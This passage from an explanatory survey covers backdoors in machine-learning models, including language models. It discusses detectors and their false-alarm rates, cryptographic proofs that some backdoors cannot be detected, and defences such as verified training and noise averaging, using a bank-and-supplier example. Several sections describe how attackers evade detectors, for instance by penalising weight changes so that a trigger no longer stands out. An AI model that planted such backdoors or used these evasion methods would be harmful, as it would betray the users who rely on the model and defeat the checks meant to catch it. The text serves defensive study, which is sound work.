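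Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. The relevant topic fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. This may be too optimistic, because an attacker whose backdoor works 13% of the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent.

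### Traces of a trigger in the weights

An examiner can study how fine-tuning changed a suspicious model's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to recover part of a trigger from these changes. The method was tested on small models like the one that agreed with wrong answers after the phrase "Quartz ledger:".

The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's to get a table of changes, ΔW. For each word fragment k in the vocabulary, it takes the activations x that the fragment produces in the base model and calculates

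s(k) = size of ΔW × x(k)

A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the model processes that fragment. But fine-tuning affects some fragments more than others even when there is no backdoor, and the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. So the method compares each score with the scores for the same fragment in several clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (s(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

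Suppose "the" scores 50, and clean models give it an average of 49 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 12, and clean models give it an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 8. The method returns the fragment with the highest z.

After finalizing the method, its developer tested it on 14 backdoored models whose triggers had not been used to design it. In all 14, the method's top answer was part of the real trigger. An early version of the check for whether a model has a backdoor at all flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. After a correction for the size of the changes, it flagged none.

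The same work shows that an attacker could defeat the method by penalising changes during training that would make the trigger stand out. In one experiment, the method then failed on both triggers at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Unlike the attempt to evade activation matching, this had no downside for the attacker. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but a longer list would probably also produce more false alarms.

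The models were also small, with at most about half a billion weights, and detection seems to get harder as models grow. The paper cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on models with 7 billion. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues similarly found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the examiner had reference models, but was much weaker on large, complex ones.

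### How often a flag would be right

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a detector with a fairly high false positive rate could also do that by luck. The highest rate f that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05

so f is about 20.6%. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower.

The upper limit matters because compromised models are probably rare. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and one in 1,000 is compromised. The scanner would find 88 of the 100 compromised models. If its false positive rate were 20.6%, it would also flag about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flags that were right would be

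88 / (88 + 20,600) ≈ 0.4%

The table shows how this share depends on the false positive rate. The last column gives the number of clean models the researchers would have to test without a false alarm to support each rate at 95% confidence.

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right | Clean models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 20,600 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 1% | 999 | 8% | 300 |
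| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 30,000 |

No one knows whether one model in 1,000 is a realistic figure. If the bank used a language model and thought there was a 1% chance that its supplier had planted a backdoor, a flag would raise that chance to about 4% if the false positive rate were 20.6%, or to 47% if it were 1%. Either result would justify an investigation but would not prove that the supplier had done anything wrong.

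This scanner also gives a candidate trigger with each flag, which the bank could try on new prompts. This makes false alarms easier to deal with, though the answer might still be unclear. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made one clean model's answers to unrelated questions unusually alike, and the phrase almost reached the threshold for a flag. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural trojans" and found that models often develop them by learning shortcuts from their training data. A buyer would want to know about one even if the supplier was honest.

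A clean scan can be more informative than a flag. If the scanner really caught 88% of backdoors and the bank started with a 1% suspicion, then after a clean scan the suspicion would be about

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

By comparison, passing the held-out test reduced the suspicion only from 1% to 0.999%. But if the scanner caught only 10% of the kind of backdoor this supplier would plant, the suspicion after a clean scan would still be 0.9%. So the value of a clean scan depends on whether the 88% holds for backdoors unlike those in the experiment.

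### From laboratory backdoors to unknown ones

Some evidence suggests that detectors can work on backdoors their designers did not make. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner caught both models they had downloaded from other developers, though these had the same trigger as the models the team had made. Haselhorst and colleagues got clear signals from several models that other researchers had altered using different training methods.

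Most of the other evidence is less encouraging. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier detectors on their models, neither did as well as its developers had claimed. One of them, ICLScan, found at most two-thirds of the backdoors in any family of models and none in one family, and it required exact knowledge of what the backdoor did. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on images often fail on language and take a lot of work to adapt.

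Laboratory backdoors may also be unusually easy to find because researchers put the trigger in so many of the training examples. Half of the fine-tuning examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' simpler experiment contained the trigger, and 40% of Kumar's did. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised examples in one of their own models, which was trained on data where only about 5% of examples contained the trigger. The models and triggers also differed in other ways, so the lower share may not be the reason. But Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents in a huge dataset can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a scanner that relies on memorised examples could miss a backdoor planted that way.

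Reese and colleagues are especially pessimistic about large language models. They write that attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers, which makes traditional detection methods obsolete. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, published less than two weeks later, suggest that this overstates the problem when the trigger is a fixed phrase. The detectors are less useful for triggers that depend on meaning or context. Activation matching is the most promising of them for these triggers because it can detect related topics.

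In these experiments, the altered language models all learned their backdoors from training examples, and the detectors search for the traces that such training leaves. But a supplier that controls the weights can also construct a backdoor directly, which the experiments did not test. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no efficient method could find such a backdoor, even with full white-box access.

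## Proofs that some compromises cannot be detected, and defences that do not need detection

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues published the first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable, in the same paper that introduced the bank and Snoogle. The proofs rest on widely used cryptographic assumptions and cover some kinds of model much better than others. A few defences work even against undetectable backdoors, because they stop the supplier from planting one or make it useless without anyone having to find it.

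### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first trains a model and returns it with a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer.

Now suppose the bank receives a model without knowing whether it came from this training program or an honest one. A detector examines the model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is

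|P("backdoored" if the model has a backdoor) − P("backdoored" if the model is clean)|

A detector that flags 88% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones has an advantage of 87 percentage points. One that flags half of each has no advantage and is no better than a coin toss.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n that the supplier chooses. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Its advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. By raising n, the supplier makes detection much harder with little extra work.

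The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for detectors that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for detectors that receive the complete weights.

Measuring accuracy on held-out data is an efficient test, so by definition an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower that accuracy. Many of the altered models in the experiments also scored as well as clean ones, but without this guarantee.

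### Why more queries do not help

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be one, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Mathematicians have not proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

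The proof uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. The altered model gives the same answers as the original on all other inputs.

Random testing has almost no chance of hitting a valid signature. If one input in 2¹²⁸ carried one, a computer that had tried a trillion inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in 800 million of finding one. A cleverer search does not help either, because any input on which the two models differ contains a valid signature. An efficient program that found such an input would therefore be an efficient method of forging signatures, and the theorem assumes that no such method exists.

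Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor non-replicable. Collecting a hundred altered applications would not help bank staff produce a new one. Staff with the weights could not find a triggering input either, but they might notice that part of the network checks signatures, because the researchers did not try to hide it. The theorem therefore does not establish white-box undetectability.

Further training may not remove a compromise. The researchers prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and does not change under any amount of gradient descent. A careful buyer could notice this, however. A bank that ran a few rounds of training and saw that no weight had changed would have good reason to ask the supplier why.

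The bank's short form also partly protects it. The signature has to fit into the details that the customer changes, and common signature schemes need hundreds of binary digits. Age, income and loan amount together allow about 160 trillion combinations, or only about 47 binary digits. Names and addresses can hold more, but a name that encoded a signature would probably look like gibberish to a loan officer. Images and long documents have plenty of room, so this attack is better suited to models that process them.

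### Tampering with only the random numbers

The white-box theorems cover much narrower classes of model. The main one applies to networks trained with a method called random Fourier features. These networks have a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, and each unit in it applies a cosine to the weighted sum of its inputs. Training sets only the weights that combine the units' outputs.

A malicious supplier can run the algorithm exactly as the bank specified, on the data the bank provided, and tamper only with the source of random numbers. The altered numbers contain a pattern that the supplier's key exploits. No efficient test can distinguish the altered numbers from honest ones, even if the bank has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

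This proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and one of the problems is to work out how close together its nearest points are. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for hundreds of dimensions, even with a quantum computer. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of max(0, …) units. That result assumes it is hard to find a group of mutual acquaintances that someone has hidden in a large random social network.

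These backdoors are easy to copy because the key is a fixed change that works on every input. Anyone who compares one application with its altered version learns the key.

The cosine backdoor has a worse problem. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people without the key can efficiently find altered inputs even stronger than those the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needed much smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. If outsiders can do better without the key, the backdoor adds no new vulnerability, because an honestly trained model must have the same weakness. Otherwise, people could tell the two models apart by searching for altered inputs.

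### A backdoor that unlimited computing power would not reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to give the key holder a real advantage and to cover networks with many layers. Their theorem applies if a network meets three conditions:

- its first layer is a frozen set of random numbers that compresses n input values into a much smaller number, m;
- its later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much;
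- its inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Again the supplier tampers only with the random numbers. The difference between the altered and honest models, measured as the greatest advantage any detector could have, is at most about

ε = √(m/n)

if one ignores constants and logarithmic factors. This limit applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power. For a network that compressed a million inputs to 100 values, ε would be about 1%. A detector that started from even odds would then guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

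This is weaker than the 2022 definition in one respect. A 1% advantage is tiny, but √(m/n) is not negligible in the technical sense, and the researchers describe an efficient test that achieves roughly that advantage.

Adding this backdoor's key to an input changes every value in it but leaves the output almost the same, so Snoogle could not use the key to turn a refusal into an approval. It could, however, take an approved application, change many of the details and expect nearly the same score. A system that compares images might be a more natural target, because the key would make it treat two different pictures as similar.

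Under lattice assumptions, people without the key cannot efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close as those the key holder can find. The key holder's guaranteed advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m), though each additional layer can reduce it.

| Result | What the detector may examine | Models covered | Unproved assumption | What the key allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
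| Goldwasser and colleagues, digital signatures | Outputs only | Any | One-way functions exist | A slight change to any input that gives a chosen output |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine units | Weights, data and random numbers | One random hidden layer | Lattice problems are hard | A slight change that reverses the answer |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, max(0, …) units | Weights, data and random numbers | One random hidden layer | Finding a hidden group in a random network is hard | A slight change that raises the output |
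| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the key holder's advantage | A change to every input value that barely affects the output |

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier using those numbers was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. When they added a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot, the network gave the altered picture a list of numbers closer to the original's than to another ankle boot's.

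The demonstration shows that such a network can do useful work, but not that its backdoor was undetectable. The first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 values, so √(m/n) is 0.57, which would allow a detector to do quite well. The value of 2^(n/m) is only about 8, too small to guarantee the key holder any advantage once the formula's other factors are included. The researchers leave exact estimates for real network sizes to later work.

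In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the key produced a change in the output of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search methods without the key achieved a change of 0.03, nearly 200 million times as large. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover backdoors this strong, because someone with unlimited computing power could distinguish the altered layer from an unaltered one. They think it plausible that no efficient test could do so, but they have not proved it.

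They also suggest an honest use for the same mathematics. Only whoever trained the model has the key, so they could produce it to prove they made a model that someone else claims to own.

### How far the impossibility results reach

If the assumptions hold, no efficient detector works on every model. If a company guaranteed that its scanner would find any backdoor, either the guarantee would be false or the company could break widely trusted cryptography. This applies to any kind of model the bank buys if the test only uses queries.

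Goldwasser and colleagues conclude more broadly that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". With white-box access, their theorems support this only for particular kinds of network. Typical large language models and loan classifiers don't have a frozen random first layer, so the white-box theorems leave open whether backdoors in those models can be detected.

According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and others extended the proofs in 2024 to a class of language models, using a cryptographic technique that makes programs unreadable. The technique is far too slow for practical use. The honest models in that comparison must also contain unreadable programs, so a buyer might reject them too. Two papers from 2026 deal with more ordinary image classifiers. One proves that efficient detectors fail, under an assumption like the one about hidden groups, and the other reports that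 its backdoor survived several defences.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* points out that the impossibility proofs concern attackers who construct the weights. Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data and rely on training to produce the backdoor, so the proofs also do not show that current detectors fail on ordinary backdoors. The paper's own method recovered part of the trigger from all 14 of its main test models.

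According to the same work, Kaneko argues that attackers who install a signature-based backdoor through poisoned training examples face a dilemma. The model has to learn from those examples how to check signatures. If the checker is too hard to learn, the attack fails, but if it is easy enough to learn, someone with the weights can reconstruct it. The argument is theoretical, and it does not protect the bank from its own supplier, which can set the weights however it likes.

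Nobody has shown that suppliers plant undetectable backdoors. The proofs establish that a clean scan can never rule out every backdoor, but they do not show how common undetectable ones are. A supplier that wanted a few corrupt approvals could use the crude 13.57 trigger, which already passes the bank's held-out test and needs no cryptography.

### A game in which detection is sometimes possible

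The bank may not need to decide whether a whole model is compromised. It could look at each application as it arrives and ask whether that one is triggering a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when this is possible by analysing a game:

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an honest model.
2. Chance selects one input from the population to be the trigger.
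3. The attacker builds an altered model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and disagrees with the honest model on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender sees the full model in either case. Guessing wins half the time, so a defender's success is measured by how much more often it wins than that.

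The answer depends on how flexible the class of models is. Statisticians measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers is produced by some model in the class. Rules of the form "approve if income is above a certain amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because a single applicant can be approved by one rule and refused by another, but no rule can approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. The four-number loan score from the beginning has a VC dimension of 4, while large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions.

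If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − c × VC dimension × ε)

where c stays within fixed limits. The defender's method explains why. It collects the suspect model's answers on a random sample of ordinary inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with what the model actually does. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Each sample has to be much larger than the VC dimension, or the predictions will be poor. It also has to be much smaller than 1/ε, or it will probably include an input on which the attacker changed the answer. Both are possible only if the VC dimension times ε is small.

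Suppose the supplier altered a four-number score so that it was wrong on one application in a million. With about 2,000 sampled applications, a prediction would fail at most 4/2,000 (0.2%) of the time because of imperfect learning and at most 2,000/1,000,000 (0.2%) because of altered answers. The total is at most 0.4%, and the vote reduces it further. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion and the same ε, the product of the VC dimension and ε is 1,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

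Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. Some classes have an efficient defence even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. For decision trees of moderate size, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once if all inputs are equally likely. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, a class that includes almost anything a supplier might deliver.

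Step 2, the random choice of trigger, is the weakest point for the bank because a real supplier chooses its own. Christiano and colleagues need the trigger to be random because an attacker who could pick it could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. The assumption suits a supplier that has to favour whichever customer happens to pay before delivery, but not one that can search for the input most likely to escape notice.

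### Proving how the supplier trained the model

The bank could instead try to prevent tampering. A supplier can use methods called verifiable computation to produce a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The bank can check the proof with much less work than training would take, and will almost certainly reject a false one.

The proof must also cover the random numbers. In the white-box attacks, the supplier follows the agreed program faithfully and cheats only on those, so a proof that left them to the supplier would certify a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three arrangements:

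- the bank supplies the random numbers;
- the supplier proves that it drew them correctly;
- several servers generate them jointly, and at least one server is honest.

Joint generation is simple. Suppose the bank and the supplier need a random digit. The supplier picks 7 and sends the bank a sealed commitment to it, which the supplier cannot change later. The bank then announces 6. They open the commitment, add the two digits to get 13, and keep the last digit, 3. Neither side could steer the result, because each chose its digit before seeing the other's.

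Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing the proof takes considerably more computation than honest training, but they give no measured figure. A bigger obstacle for the bank is that the training program has to be agreed on. This defence works when a customer knows exactly what to run and only lacks the computers. A bank that hires a supplier for its expertise also relies on it to design the training, and a proof that the supplier followed its own design is little evidence that the design is honest.

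A cheaper option is to rerun only parts of the training. The supplier saves copies of the model during training, and the bank repeats some of the stretches between them to see if it gets the same result. If the bank repeats 50 of 1,000 stretches, chosen at random, it pays for 5% of the training and has a 5% chance of catching a supplier that cheated in just one stretch. The bank also has to tolerate small mismatches because computers round differently, and a supplier might hide something in them.

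In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed more targeted checks for verifying which data a developer used. The developer commits in advance to the seed that determines its random choices, and hands over its training data and saved copies of the model. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so if a saved copy does no better than usual on the batch it supposedly just learned from, the record is probably false. These checks provide statistical evidence rather than mathematical proof, and a few hundred poisoned documents among millions would be much harder to notice than a large missing dataset. Even a perfectly verified dataset can contain poison, so the bank would still need to check the data.

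### Adding random noise to the inputs

A backdoor that depends on exact details may stop working if those details change slightly. The bank could run each application through the model many times, adding a different random amount to the loan request each time, and average the scores. If the trigger is an amount ending in 13.57, hardly any of the altered requests will contain it.

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. Suppose the model's scores lie between −1 and 1, positive scores mean approval, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any two inputs, the averaged scores differ by at most

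3.84 × distance between the inputs / σ

This holds for every model, however maliciously the supplier designed it. Suppose a customer requests a $5,000 loan, gets an averaged score of −0.8, and changes the request to $5,013.57. With σ = $100, the averaged score can rise by at most 3.84 × 13.57/100, or about 0.52. It stays below −0.2, so the bank still refuses the loan.

Averaging also blurs legitimate differences. If the right answers vary smoothly and the inputs are evenly spread over their range, the average error increases by at most

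2 × L × σ × √d

where L is the most that the right score can change per unit of input and d is the number of inputs that receive noise. If the right score changes by at most 0.0002 per dollar and only the loan amount gets noise, the limit is 2 × 0.0002 × 100 × 1 = 0.04. Real applications are not evenly spread, but the bank can measure the loss of accuracy by running its 10,000 held-out applications through the averaged model.

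The guarantee applies to an exact average, which the bank can only estimate. Under standard sampling bounds, the bank needs about 740 runs to estimate it within 0.1 at 95% confidence, and about 74,000 to estimate it within 0.01. A small loan classifier could do 740 runs almost instantly, but for a large language model, multiplying the computation for every decision by 740 would rarely be acceptable.

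The supplier can also adapt. If it knows that σ is $100, it can plant a trigger that requires a change of several thousand dollars, or one built to survive noise. The bank could respond by adding more noise, but too much would make the model useless for honest customers. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the method does not give absolute immunity.

This defence also does not cover every compromise. Adding noise to the loan amount does not stop a model from refusing one customer by name or changing its behaviour after a certain date. It would not stop the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues either, because their key makes different inputs get similar scores, and averaging only ensures that similar inputs do.

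### Correcting the answers without finding the backdoor

If the bank knows something about how the correct score depends on the inputs, it can sometimes work out the score the model should have given. Suppose the correct score follows a straight line as the loan amount changes. The correct score for any amount is then halfway between the correct scores for two amounts equally far above and below it.

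A customer asks for $5,013.57, and the compromised model gives a score of 1. The bank picks a random distance, $100.37, and queries the model at $4,913.20 and $5,113.94. The scores are −0.42 and −0.46, which average −0.44, so the bank refuses the loan. It reached this decision without checking the model for a backdoor or using the score for $5,013.57, the one input where the backdoor was active. If the model is wrong on one input in 10,000 and each query is equally likely to land on any input, the chance that either score is wrong is at most one in 5,000. Repeating the procedure with other distances and taking the median makes a wrong result even less likely.

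Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan developed defences of this general kind in 2024. According to Christiano and colleagues, one version corrects the answer to a single input and needs only black-box access. It is efficient if the right answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, which is a sum of powers such as x² and x³. Another produces an entire clean model, for functions that can be largely described by a few wave-like patterns.

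These methods never try to identify a backdoor, so the impossibility theorems do not apply to them. In the loan example, each repetition takes only two extra queries. The assumption about the right answers is harder to meet, because it has to be true of the world whatever the supplier does to the model. Nobody knows that loan repayment follows a straight line or a simple curve, and it probably doesn't, at least not closely. If it did, the bank could fit the curve to its own past loans and would hardly need the supplier's model.
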